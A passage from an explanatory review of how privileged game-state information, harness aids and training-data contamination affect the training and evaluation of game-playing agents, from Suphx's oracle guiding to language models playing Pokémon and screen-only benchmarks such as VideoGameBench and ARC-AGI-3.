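*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls the difference between the two policies the imitation gap, and shows that the student averages out whatever only the teacher knows. If π* is the teacher's policy and b(s) is the probability of state s given the student's history, the student learns

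π(a | h) = Σₛ b(s) π*(a | s).

This average can be a poor policy even when there is nothing to investigate. In another example from *Guided Policy Optimization*, the student should always open the left door, for an expected reward of 1, but copying the teacher makes it choose at random and earn 0.75 on average. These figures would fit a prize of 2 behind the left door half the time and a prize of 1 behind the right door otherwise. The teacher picks the winning door each time, so its choices do not show that the left door is better for a student who cannot see where the prize is.

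*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that copying can fail in this way when the teacher acts very differently in states that the student cannot tell apart, and gives a condition under which copying works. Driving probably comes much closer to meeting such a condition than the tiger problem, because a forward-facing camera shows most of what the driver needs and the car rarely has to detour just to gather information.

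One of several proposed remedies is to let the student learn from its own rewards as well as from the teacher. *Bridging the Imitation Gap* adjusts the balance between the two, using a second actor that tries to reproduce the teacher's actions from the student's observations. *TGRL* (2023) also combines the two signals, which gives the student a reason to depart from the teacher and gather information. In the tiger problem, the student would then learn that listening raises its total reward. *Guided Policy Optimization* argues that such methods leave much of the privileged information unused and may waste the considerable effort spent training the teacher.

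Other methods change the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) penalizes it for entering states where the student cannot match its actions. In one task, the teacher learned to open a drawer without blocking the student's camera. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), which trains walking robots, limits the teacher's inputs mostly to things the student can infer and gives the rest of the hidden information to the teacher's critic. This makes the teacher weaker but easier to copy. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), Song, Rohatgi and colleagues found that the best-performing expert is not always the best one to copy, and that adding noise to its movements during training can help. In their experiments, whether copying an expert worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning depended on how random the hidden dynamics were.

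### Withdrawing the information gradually

In mahjong, each player has up to 13 private tiles, and on average more than 10⁴⁸ hidden arrangements are consistent with what a player can see. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) describes a mahjong program from Microsoft Research Asia that began training with access to all of this hidden information. The team had found that copying an all-seeing player "does not work well", so they turned the all-seeing player itself into one that sees only what a normal player can see.

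They call the method oracle guiding. The network starts with two sets of inputs, the normal features xₙ that any player may see and the perfect features xₒ, which include the opponents' tiles and the tiles still to be drawn. It chooses actions from

π(a | xₙ, δₜxₒ),

where δₜ here is a random mask of ones and zeros, not the critic's error. Each entry keeps its feature with probability γₜ and erases it otherwise. Li and colleagues first train the network with γₜ = 1, then lower γₜ gradually to 0, at which point the network receives nothing that a human player could not see. Training continues for a while after that, with a learning rate one tenth as large and without some of the samples that would cause the biggest updates. Without these precautions, the final stage was unstable and brought no further improvement.

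Unlike a student that only copies its teacher, this network keeps learning from rewards as it gradually loses its privileged view. In the tiger problem, such an agent would increasingly have to act without seeing which door hides the tiger, so it would have a reason to start listening.

After 1.5 million training games each, the version of the program with oracle guiding ranked higher than an otherwise similar version without it, though Li and colleagues show the difference only in a chart. On Tenhou, a Japanese mahjong site, the finished program reached a long-run rank of 8.74 dan over 5,760 games. Top human players averaged 7.46, and the two best earlier programs reached about 6.6. Nobody can tell how much of the 1.28 dan lead over top human players came from oracle guiding, because the finished program also learned from the records of strong human players and used a separate network to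 divide the reward for a game among its rounds.

### Claims about play and claims about learning

Suphx's rank is a fair measure of how well it plays mahjong with a normal player's information, even though it trained with hidden information. A human player can also study opponents' hands after a game and still play the next one honestly. AlphaStar's critic also gave it no information about the opponent during its matches with people, though its playing interface may have given it advantages.

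A practical test is to disconnect everything that had access to the hidden state and see whether the agent can still play. Chen's student can drive without its teacher or the overhead map, and Suphx no longer receives the perfect features.

If an agent's critic read positions from the simulator during training, its developers cannot say that it learned to play from the screen alone, even if it now plays using only the screen. They must also disclose the critic's access when they compare the agent's learning speed with that of a screen-only method. In AlphaStar's ablation, two agents with the same actor and the same amount of training won 82% and 22% of their games because their critics received different information. A reader who did not know this might credit the whole gap to a better learning algorithm.

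A method that needs the game's true state during training works only if someone can supply that state, which may rule out commercial games with no programming interface.

### Rewards from the game's memory

The reward used in training can also depend on hidden state. Louette and colleagues reward their drone for reducing its true distance to the target, a number that the drone never receives. The drone doesn't need the simulator after training, so this reward doesn't undermine claims about how the finished drone flies, but it does rule out claiming that the drone learned from its camera alone. If the finished agent received the reward as an input, the reward would be an observation and could be privileged during play too.

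A reward, unlike an unbiased critic, can change the policy that the agent is trying to learn. *AtlasVA* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses both harmless and deliberate versions of such rewards. It trains a small vision-language model on grid puzzles, indoor navigation and robot manipulation. It reads positions from the simulator and builds separate maps of promising and dangerous places.

For each step from position p to position p′, the agent receives a reward of Φ(p′) − Φ(p), where Φ is the value of a position on the promising map. If the map stays fixed and rewards are not discounted, these rewards add up to the value of the last position minus the value of the first, so an agent that walks in a circle gains nothing. The agent also receives a penalty for entering dangerous positions, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this intentionally changes the best policy to favour safer routes.

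One paper is unusually explicit about access. Its appendix lists the internal variables that the system reads in each environment, such as the positions of the boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, and states that this access is "strictly confined" to building maps and computing rewards during training. The trained model's success rate averaged 0.93, compared with 0.78 for the strongest open-source baseline. In Sokoban, it reached about 0.80 within 140 training steps, while a baseline that relied on written rules stayed around 0.25 or below. The disclosure shows that the faster learning came partly from rewards based on the simulator's state.

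During tests, the model receives the maps as extra images alongside the normal picture, which seems to conflict with the stated boundary. For an unfamiliar layout, the software computes the maps during the test, including the distances to the targets and the corners where a box could get stuck. Software could in principle recover the layout from the picture, but Wang and colleagues describe only the simulator's internal state as its source. If the test maps also come from that state, the model receives structured observations during play, with some of the route-finding already done. The maps would reveal no hidden information in the grid puzzles, which show their whole layout on the screen, but a score of 0.79 in Sokoban would still not be a screen-only result.

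## Language models playing Pokémon: memory read-outs and the screenshot-only run

Language models that played Pokémon in 2025 also received maps and positions from the game's internal state throughout play. Each model ran inside a harness, the software that supplies its inputs, tools and memory and carries out its actions. In the early Pokémon games, made for Nintendo's handheld Game Boy, the player explores towns and caves, fights turn-based battles and wins badges from eight gyms. These games rarely demand quick reactions, so a slow model can play them, but it has to navigate for thousands of moves.

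### One turn in a 2025 harness

Claude Plays Pokémon, a live stream run by David Hershey of Anthropic, made the format popular in early 2025. Hershey also published a simplified version of the harness. An anonymous developer extended it and ran models from three companies in it, as *Research Notes* (2025) describes. In a harness of this kind, a turn goes roughly like this:

1. The emulator stops, and the harness takes a screenshot.
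2. The harness reads the emulated console's RAM and turns selected values into text. These include the name of the place, the player's coordinates, any dialogue, and the levels and health of the party (the creatures the player is carrying).
3. It draws a grid over the screenshot, with red squares on tiles that the player cannot enter and cyan squares on those that the player can.
4. The model receives all of this along with its own earlier notes. It then presses buttons or asks a navigation tool to walk to a particular tile.
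5. From time to time, the model condenses its history into a summary, and a second copy of the model looks for mistakes.

The dialogue text is a structured observation, because the same words are already on the screen. The coordinates are mostly a structured observation too, since a player could work them out by counting steps, although the game never displays them. The party's levels and health save the agent an inspection, since a person has to open a menu to see them all. The place name also saves an inspection, because a person may have to find a sign or open the town map.

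The coloured overlay is harder to classify. It adds nothing when a wall is clearly drawn, but when the drawing is ambiguous, it gives the model information that a person would have to walk into the tile to get. A map can also contain hidden information if it shows rooms that the player has not yet entered.

The navigation tool typically looks up which tiles are passable and finds a way around obstacles that the model may not have noticed. The agent as a whole then uses privileged data, even though that data would not appear in a log of the model's inputs. The notes give the model no privileged information, since they contain only what the model wrote.

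The models needed this help. *Research Notes* reports that without the place name, they invented a location and acted on it, and without the overlay, they could not tell where they could walk. Even with the overlay, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 usually mistook the bed or a plant in the first room for the stairs, and often spent 50 to 70 actions finding the way out. When the developer replaced the screenshot with a map of passable tiles from RAM, almost none of the models could turn it into a usable map of the area. Like the Atari agents, they could not always use the information they were given.

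### Whether Gemini had overtaken Claude

In April 2025, Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had got much further in Pokémon than Claude. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, streamed the run as Gemini Plays Pokémon. Logan Kilpatrick, who led Google's AI Studio product, acknowledged in the announcement that Claude had used "a different agent harness".

Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude with about a third as many actions. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) examined this difference. The table combines Bradshaw's description of the harnesses with a later comparison from *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026).

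| | Claude Plays Pokémon | Gemini Plays Pokémon |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Red | Blue (nearly identical) |
| Picture | Screenshot with a coordinate grid and passable tiles marked | Screenshot with more detailed text labels |
| Facts from the game's state | Location, walkable tiles, party statistics | Positions of objects, properties of tiles, where the player can walk |
| Text map | None listed | Minimap |
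| Navigation | Tool that walks to a chosen tile on the screen | Second copy of Gemini that plans routes |
| Memory | Saved notes and summaries | Saved notes, map markers and summaries |
| Critic | Second copy of Claude | Second copy of Gemini |
| Main changes to the harness | Before the stream began | During the run |
| Actions by mid-April | About 215,000 | About 68,000 |

Bradshaw thought the labels and minimap gave Gemini a significant advantage, because neither model could read the screen well, but that Claude might have the better navigation tool. A commenter disagreed about the tool, because Claude could send the player only to places on the screen and still had to work out how to get around a large obstacle, while Gemini's route planner could plan a route across half a map that the player had already explored.

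Zhang denied that the help was cheating. In a Q&A archived as *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang wrote that the interventions improved Gemini's general reasoning and "were never specific hints". An earlier version, which Bradshaw quotes, mentioned one near-exception. To get around a bug in the game, Zhang had told Gemini that it needed to talk to a certain character twice to get a key.

Supporters of the harness also argued that its extras only made up for a weakness in the models. Briefly's *Why Google Gemini's Pokemon success isn't all it's cracked up to be* quotes the argument that people build mental maps as they play, that models could not yet do this unaided, and that the minimap "compensates for that limitation". The Decoder likewise described the text map as a substitute for human-like spatial awareness.

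This is a good reason to build the minimap, but if the harness identifies buildings that a model can't tell from open ground, the run no longer tests whether the model can see them. Bradshaw made a similar point about tools in general, saying that with too much help, "we're hardly even testing the models, just the harnesses". Bradshaw thought Pokémon could be a good test of language models only if they managed mostly on their own.

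One commenter replied that nobody had claimed the comparison was rigorous, and asked why getting this far with a fairly light harness should not count as a win. It is a win for Gemini and Zhang's harness together, but it doesn't establish that Gemini was the better model. Zhang agreed, asking viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark and crediting Gemini's lead to a "better framework". *Research Notes* describes informal tests of both models in much the same harness, which left the developer unconvinced that Gemini was meaningfully better. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full games.

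Gemini finished the game on May 2, 2025, after 813 hours. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) distinguishes this run, during which Zhang kept changing the harness, from a second one that began on May 22 with a fixed harness. The second run took 406.5 hours and is the better evidence, because Zhang no longer repaired the harness when Gemini got stuck. It also used a newer version of the model, so the halved time can't be attributed to the finished harness alone.

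*DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google's admission that Gemini "struggled to utilize the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen directly", which is why the harness extracted text from RAM. The essay heads its next anecdote "Gemini didn't need to see the screen." The 406-hour run is therefore evidence of planning and persistence over a very long task, but it provides little evidence about vision.

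### Separating the harness from the model

The same problem affects other tests of agents. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark with a standardized harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own.

Karten and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the model and the harness in the PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at NeurIPS 2025. They describe each agent by its model and five features of its harness: what game state it receives, its tools, its memory, how it gets feedback on its decisions, and whether anyone has trained the model for the task. Researchers can then hold the harness fixed and change the model, or the reverse. Agents had to play Pokémon Emerald as far as the first gym badge, through 15 milestones. Unlike in the streams, the game kept running while the agent chose its next action.

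The organizers ran five leading models in the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes. When the organizers switched to general-purpose coding harnesses such as Claude Code, models lost track of their progress over thousands of decisions. With no harness, leading models completed "effectively 0%" of the task.

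The coding harnesses are the most informative comparison, because Karten and colleagues list the same game state for them as for their own: the picture, the map, the party and the contents of the player's bag. Their difficulties therefore came from something other than the game state they received, such as memory or the lack of a separate critic. The 0% result is less useful for judging privileged observations, because removing the harness took away the state text, the tools and the memory at once, and any of these could have been essential. To measure the value of the state text, the organizers would have needed to remove it alone, as LiveCraft did with its text readout.

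The paper is also unclear about what the agents could see. One passage says they received the picture and limited facts about the party, while items and dynamic obstacles stayed hidden, but the comparison of harnesses lists the map and the bag among the inputs. The organizers' harness also included a helper that diagnosed navigation failures by checking the situation against "ground truth" map data. The test was not screen-only, though having a standard test made the results much easier to compare.

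Competitors could build their own agents. Of 22 teams, six finished, and four of them described their methods in the paper:

| Team | Method | Information besides the picture | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatz | Scripts written by a language model, then refined by reinforcement learning | Game-state inputs | 40:13 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Reinforcement learning | Exact coordinates, location, milestones reached | 1:14:43 |
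| Anthonys | Language model with route-finding | Walkable tiles from the game's memory | 1:29:17 |
| Deepest | Language model with tools | Map of explored tiles, guidebook, pictures of destinations | 2:04:29 |

The three fastest of these agents all used internal game data, but their methods differ too much to show how much the data helped. Heatz and Hamburg also trained neural networks that respond much faster than a language model, which matters when the game keeps running while the agent decides.

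Deepest made "the absence of privileged game state" a design principle. Its route-finder used only tiles the agent had already observed, though the team does not explain whether software recognized those tiles in the picture or read them as data. Deepest finished in 649 actions, the fewest of any team, compared with 1,608 for Heatz. (An action can contain several button presses, so the count favours agents that send longer sequences.) An agent could evidently finish efficiently without the game's full map, but the team had given this one a guidebook covering where to go next and which starting creature to choose.

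The competition's other track consisted of battles between two players, where much of the opponent's team is hidden until it appears. The harness for language models converts the game into structured text without revealing this hidden information. One winner, a search program called FoulPlay, inferred it without privileged observations. FoulPlay started with outside knowledge, in the form of statistics about the teams people usually choose, then ruled out possibilities as the battle went on, for example by using the damage from an attack to narrow down the attacker's strength.

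### A run from screenshots alone

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, with "a minimal, vision-only harness". According to a caption, the model used only raw screenshots, "with no maps, navigation aids, or extra game-state information". Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with helpful tools.

If the description is accurate, the run removed every privilege in the 2025 harnesses. But Anthropic published little besides this description and a time-lapse video. Qingze Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) notes that Anthropic left out the harness code, a definition of "minimal", the number of steps and attempts, and the cost. Outsiders would have needed the code to check what the model had received, and the number of attempts to tell whether this was a typical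 run or the best of many.

People use "vision-only" loosely. Hu examined nine of the better-known open-source harnesses for Pokémon. Some advertised as screen-only also put coordinates from RAM into the prompt on every turn. In one, the model never received the screenshot. Only one gave the model nothing but screenshots. It had no memory mechanism and stopped after 100 turns.

Hu wrote a harness of about 800 lines and published it with the full log and every frame the model received. On each turn, the model gets one message containing only an enlarged screenshot with no overlay and a block of text with its own notes and a fixed question about what to do next. The program stops if the message contains anything else. The model can press buttons or rewrite its notes, and every 20 turns it replaces its history with a summary. The harness has no map, route-finder or critic. The prompt gives advice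 about procedure, such as skipping the introductory film, but none about Pokémon.

This check is much stronger evidence than a promise, because anyone can read the code and compare it with the log instead of trusting the developer's summary.

In July 2026, Fable 5 played a Chinese fan translation of FireRed in this harness. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. When it reached the 2,000-turn limit, it was on the next route and the total cost was $73.50. This was a single run that won one of the eight badges, so Hu confirmed that the model could make real progress from screenshots, but not that it could finish the game.

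Hu guessed that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost somewhere in the low thousands of dollars. The figures given for that estimate produce higher totals: if 2,000 turns advanced the game's clock by 19 minutes and a person needs 25 hours, the whole game would take about 158,000 turns and cost about $5,800. Hu also reports that the game never paused while the model was thinking, but the session lasted six and three-quarter hours, so the clock should have advanced by much more than 19 minutes. A pause would give the model extra time rather than extra information, but it would weaken the claim that Hu's conditions were at least as hard as Anthropic's in every respect.

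Later results make it less likely that the run was a fluke. In *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) tested how fast models can complete games. In its online setting, a model chooses its next action, or a short series of actions, from screenshots while the game runs. Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue in about 160,000 frames, GPT-5.6-sol in about 283,000 and Grok 4.6 in about 477,000. A fourth model, Kimi K3, stalled early in the game. At the Game Boy's rate of about 60 frames a second, Opus 5 took about 45 minutes of game time, compared with 11 minutes for the human record.

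A year and a half earlier, leading models struggled to leave the first room even with an overlay. The best earlier results from raw screenshots, on the benchmark VideoGameBench, barely went beyond the opening area. Models can now get through the early part of these games without reading memory, but they are still slow.

### Oak's Parcel

Hu was ready to report a successful replication, but then read the model's reasoning in the log. Early in FireRed, a shop clerk in the next town gives the player Oak's Parcel to take back to Professor Oak, the scientist who gave the player their first creature. The model received the parcel at turn 219, but at turn 78 it had already written in its notes that it should go north to Viridian City, "get Oak's Parcel at the Mart" and deliver it.

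The name had not appeared on the screen in the intervening 141 turns or before them, and a model could not guess it from the picture of a laboratory. It must have come from training data, which contains more than 20 years of guides to this part of the series. This is contamination, meaning that the model was trained on information about the test.

Hu had tried to prevent this with a prompt that told the model, in capital letters, not to rely on memorized knowledge of Pokémon and to trust only the screenshot and its notes. The model may have followed the instruction's wording by treating what it remembered as a guess and checking it against the screen. According to Hu, an instruction cannot switch off such knowledge. A strict ban would also make little sense, since a player needs some prior knowledge to recognize a health bar.

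Other parts of the log also suggest that the model already knew the game. The model read Chinese place names but wrote the official English ones in its notes and reasoning. The Chinese name for the first town means something like "true new town", so a translator who didn't know the game would be unlikely to render it as "Pallet Town". The model also predicted which creature the player's rival would choose, and recognized a minor opponent by a well-known line about shorts.

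The turn numbers for those last two examples are doubtful. In Hu's list of milestones, the model has already won its first battle with the rival by turn 72, six turns before it supposedly predicted the battle. The minor opponent appears at turn 1,725, on a road that opens only after the player wins the badge, which the list puts at turn 1,785. The numbers are evidently inexact, but even an error of 60 turns would still place the note about the parcel well before the parcel itself.

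In POMDP terms, remembering a game changes the player's initial belief but not the observation function O. Suppose the tiger in the earlier example were behind the same door in every episode, just as Viridian City is in the same place in every copy of FireRed. A player who had read about the game could open the other door at once and earn 10, which is 4.84 more than the best uninformed player can expect. Seeing through the door would give the same advantage, but inspecting the player's inputs would not reveal an advantage that came from memory.

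A model that receives only screenshots may therefore still know the game. The run still met the screen-only rule and matched Anthropic's description, which covered only what the harness supplied, not what the model remembered. People also replay games and read guides, so prior knowledge is not cheating by the ordinary standard. But the run cannot show that Fable 5 would find its way through an unfamiliar game from pixels alone.

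The log does not show how much the memory helped, either. A model that knows there is a parcel in Viridian City knows where to go, but not which tile it is standing on or what route to take. The model learned by bumping into ledges that it could only cross them downwards. It also took about 700 turns to reach the next city after beating the trainers in Viridian Forest, though it may have spent some of them building up its team. It doesn't seem to have been following a memorized map step by step.

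Knowing the plot had not been enough for earlier models. According to *Research Notes*, all three of its models knew that the player first meets Oak in the grass outside town, but they often mistook a laboratory assistant for him and wandered for hundreds of actions trying to advance the story. Fable 5's progress therefore probably reflects better vision, memory or reasoning as well as knowledge of the plot.

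Remembered facts can also mislead a model. Fujinuma and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro expected to need tea at a point where its version of Pokémon requires a soft drink. Karten and colleagues found that access to online guides sometimes made their agent worse because it applied advice about a different game. They therefore withheld the guides in their baseline tests.

Hu also ran Fable 5 on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal with the same harness. The model never got past Route 29, an early road, in 763 turns, during which restarts sent it back to the beginning three times. It understood that the ledges were one-way and tried one gap after another. In FireRed, it had crossed the first road in both directions and delivered the parcel by turn 278. Hu concluded that how fluently the model plays depends on how much detail it remembers about a game. It remembered the main goals in Crystal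 but seemed to know FireRed scene by scene.

This argument is much weaker than the one about the parcel. Crystal is an older game with a smaller, coarser picture, so the same model may have found it harder to see the gaps in the ledges. The layout of the road may also be harder. Crystal is well known, and models with richer harnesses have finished it. We can't tell from a single failure on one road whether the cause was poor memory of the game or poor vision.

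### Pokémon and Tuxemon

A better comparison would pair a famous game with a similar one that models are less likely to have read about. Fujinuma and colleagues did this with Pokémon and Tuxemon, an open-source game of the same type, but their models edited recorded button presses instead of playing from screenshots. Each of ten models received a recording of a successful but slow run to the first gym and had 200 attempts to make it faster. After each edit, the software replayed the recording, and the model learned whether the run still reached the gym and how long it took.

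On Pokémon, no model improved the recording by more than 1%. On Tuxemon, the two best models improved it by 6.9% and 5.9%, but four of the ten never submitted an edited version that reached the gym. The rank correlation between the two games was −0.18, where 1 means the models finished in the same order on both games, −1 means the order was reversed, and a value near 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

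Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that results on a popular game do not predict results on an unfamiliar one, and consider this consistent with contamination. The finding is also consistent with chance, because with ten models, a measured correlation of −0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.5. The Pokémon ranking is especially unreliable because all ten results were within 1% of the starting point.

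Contamination would not necessarily produce a low correlation, because the models' ranking could stay the same if they had all memorized Pokémon equally well. The starting recordings also differed, and the one for Tuxemon may have contained more waste to remove or been easier to break. Above all, editing a recording requires no vision, so the experiment cannot show how much Fable 5 or any other model relied on memorized knowledge when playing from screenshots.

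Hu proposed a more direct test, using a version of a Pokémon game with altered geography or a new level for which nobody has written a guide. A model that heads north because it remembers a city there would go the wrong way. Hu planned to run Fable 5 on such a modified game with the same harness. An informative test would need several runs on both the original and the altered map, with the same graphics and rules and routes of similar difficulty. If the model did about as well on both, its success on the original could not be due mainly to remembering the way.

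## Screen-only benchmarks: their rules, results and enforcement

Agents have also played Minecraft with and without data from inside the game, but their developers set different goals and gave them different controls, so nobody can tell from the results how much the data helped. Several newer benchmarks make comparison easier by specifying what information an agent may receive. These rules differ more than the label "screen-only" suggests, and have become harder to enforce now that many agents can write and run their own code.

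### Minecraft through two interfaces

In Minecraft, players gather blocks, craft them into tools and use better tools to reach rarer materials. Diamonds come near the end of a long chain of such steps, so researchers often use them as a goal.

Voyager (2023) played through a programming interface. OpenAI's GPT-4 received nearby blocks and creatures, its position and its inventory as text. GPT-4 acted by writing short programs, which Voyager kept in a library for reuse. Voyager's developers claimed it found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Voyager's inputs as structured observations, while *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among agents that rely on privileged game state. Both descriptions fit, because the interface could also search for ore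 inside solid rock, as X-ray cheats do for human players.

OpenAI's VPT (2022) played Minecraft using the screen, keyboard and mouse. It learned from about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing, then from rewards, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of its ten-minute games.

Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of the game and practises inside that model, has played Minecraft both with extra game data and from the screen alone. Its third version was the first agent to collect diamonds without learning from human play. It saw the picture, but it also received its inventory, health and hunger as numbers, and it crafted items by naming them instead of working through a menu. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned entirely from recordings and played without those aids, using only the picture, mouse and keyboard. It found diamonds in fewer than 1% of its hour-long games.

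DeepMind's SIMA (2024) and SIMA 2 (2025) also play from screen images, but DeepMind mainly emphasizes their ability to follow instructions in many different games. It tested SIMA 2 in Minecraft without having trained it there.

LiveCraft, the Minecraft-like benchmark described earlier, comes closest to a controlled comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 gained the most there from a text readout added to its screenshots. So in 2026 agents can play this kind of game from the screen, but a leading model still does much better when it also gets the text readout.

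### The rules of VideoGameBench

VideoGameBench tests vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on popular games from the 1990s such as Doom II and Kirby's Dream Land. Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *VideoGameBench*, wrote unusually precise rules about what the models may receive:

| Input | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Raw frames from the game | Yes |
| A basic description of the objective and controls | Yes |
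| The agent's own notes | Yes |
| Overlays on the picture, such as a grid or a map of places visited | No |
| Data from the game's memory, or tools that read it | No |
| Information that other software extracts from the visible screen | No |
| Rewards or progress signals during play | No |
| Other hints, or human help during the run | No |

The ban on software that extracts information from the screen is stricter than necessary to protect hidden information, but such software would do some of the reading that Zhang and colleagues wanted to test.

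The benchmark also scores agents from screen images, so it does not need to read the game's memory. Software compares each frame with images from walkthrough videos to find the furthest checkpoint the agent has reached.

At launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for first with 0.48%. Each got 4.8% of the way through Kirby's Dream Land and failed to reach the first checkpoint in the other nine games. VideoGameBench Lite pauses the game while the model thinks. The best score on its three games was 1.6%, again entirely from Kirby.

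A person completed the first levels of a few games with the same information, so an unusable interface does not explain these scores. The models often misread the picture. One spent all its ammunition in Doom II on an enemy that was already dead. They also forgot where they had been and what they were trying to do, and a perfect readout of the current state might not have prevented that.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no checkpoint in Pokémon Crystal, although it had recently finished Pokémon Blue on a stream. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to their stricter rules, which probably explain most of it. But the streamed run also continued for hundreds of hours, whereas VideoGameBench ends a run that makes too little progress.

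VideoGameBench scores for 2026 models are hard to find, so the launch scores are now mainly of historical interest. Models have clearly improved at this kind of play since launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed with a vision-only harness, as Claude Fable 5 had done.

### Removable aids and browser games

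A benchmark can make aids removable instead of banning them. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides a harness for six games with separate perception, memory and reasoning modules that researchers can switch on and off. Comparing scores with and without the perception module, while keeping everything else the same, measures how much it helps a particular model in a particular game. The Pokémon streams had no such control. Only the score without the perception module can support a claim about reading the screen, but the two scores together are more informative than either alone.

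GameWorld (2026), which has 170 tasks across 34 browser games, goes back to fixed inputs. The agent receives the task, the available controls and screenshots. Han and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on it with VISTA, a harness that stores every frame unaltered. The model can retrieve old frames, enlarge part of a picture and read the exact colour values of chosen pixels. With VISTA, it did better than the benchmark's novice human players.

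VISTA gives the model no hidden information, since everything comes from frames the game has already shown. But the exact colour values are structured observations that software extracts from the screen, so VISTA would probably break VideoGameBench's rules even though it meets GameWorld's. Agents under both sets of rules play from screenshots, but they get different help reading them.

### Using the true state to find out what went wrong

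A benchmark can also openly supply the true game state to learn why an agent fails. PlayScriptBench, which Tong and colleagues released in November 2026, asks a model to write a program that plays a browser game on its own. After exploring the game, the model writes code to find objects in the picture, then functions that turn those findings into useful facts (such as the nearest obstacle), and finally a strategy.

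By default, the benchmark tests the strategy with oracle perception, replacing the model's own perception code and functions with reference versions that supply the true state. Poor vision therefore cannot explain bad play in this setting.

Tong and colleagues tested 13 models on 16 games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.46 for observation, which covers the perception code and the functions built on it, and 0.335 for strategy. Separate scores can reveal different weaknesses. In running games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.24 for observation and 0.639 for strategy, so it would benefit more from better vision, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.59 and 0.185 and would benefit more from better planning.

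The benchmark also gives a joint score, which averaged 0.155. Tong and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the observation score by the strategy score (0.463 × 0.335 is about 0.155), not by running a program that uses its own perception. The product is a useful warning that both parts matter, because it is zero if either score is zero.

Actual play could be better or worse than the product. If a model's perception code scores 0.5 and its functions and strategy are perfect, its observation score is the average of 0.5 and 1, which makes the joint score 0.75. The program might still play perfectly if the code misreads only facts that do not affect play, such as the score display, but it might crash at once and score almost nothing if the code misreads the position of the next obstacle. Measuring actual play requires running the program with the model's own perception code, which the benchmark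 offers as a separate mode.

The strategy average is low even though the programs had the true state, so these models would have struggled with perfect vision too. But none of the 13 models was among the strongest available in November 2026, and writing a complete controller in advance is a different skill from choosing one action at a time.

### A better harness with the same model

A Pac-Man study shows how much a harness that reads the game's state can change a result. In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to play the game. The harness read the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts from the game engine and used them to propose routes, for example to collect pellets or avoid a ghost. The model saw a screenshot, a summary and the proposed routes, then picked a route, and the harness made the individual moves.

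Wang and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and changed two parts of the harness. They tested a basic and an improved version of the safety check that decided which routes were acceptable. They also compared recalculating the route after every move with following the chosen route until it ended or became unsafe. The table shows how many of 64 games on one map the agent cleared.

| Route-following | Safety check | No extra lives | Three extra lives |
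|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculated every move | Basic | 7 | 40 |
| Recalculated every move | Improved | 18 | 59 |
| Followed to the end | Basic | 9 | 39 |
| Followed to the end | Improved | 27 | 62 |

With three extra lives, the two changes together raised the clear rate from 62.5% to 96.9%. Most of the gain came from the improved safety check, which alone raised the number of clears from 40 to 59. Someone who saw only the first and last results might easily have concluded that the model had learned to play better.

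All four versions of the harness had access to the game's state, so the experiment does not show how well the agent would do without it. In a separate test, the adapted model transcribed the whole map correctly from 427 of 531 screenshots (80.4%), so a harness that relied on those readings would have had at least one wrong cell in about a fifth of the frames. Wang and colleagues have begun work on a version that tracks the game from screenshots and public feedback, and uses the engine's private state only for diagnosis and scoring.

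### ARC-AGI-3: a screen delivered as text

ARC-AGI-3 makes "screen-only" harder to define, because its official interface shows the model everything on the screen without sending it an image. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of short puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by taking actions and seeing what changes.

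People see the grid as a picture, while the official harness sends each frame to the model as text. Turning a StarCraft picture into data means identifying units and measuring their health, but this text gives little more than the colour of each cell. It does not identify which cells form an object, which object the player controls or what anything does. The text is therefore a structured observation without hidden information.

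The format still affects how well models play, and they sometimes do better with images than with text. Han and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. When they replaced the text with images in the official harness, the model's score rose from 13.33 to 47.32 out of 100. In the full VISTA harness, though, the two formats produced similar scores.

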